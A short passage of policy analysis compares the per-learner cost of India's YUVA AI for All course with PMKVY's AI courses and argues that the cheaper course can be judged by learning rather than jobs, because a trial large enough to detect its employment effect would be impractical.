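Cost is the other reason to judge a short course by learning instead of jobs. YUVA AI for All costs roughly 140 rupees per learner, and PMKVY's AI courses cost about 3,600. If a PMKVY course raised employment by three percentage points, YUVA AI for All would only have to raise it by 0.12 points to create as many jobs per rupee. A trial would need about 2.8 million people in each group to detect an effect that small, even if everyone invited completed the course. The government could reasonably fund YUVA AI for All without ever knowing whether it creates jobs, as long as the government does not claim that it does.
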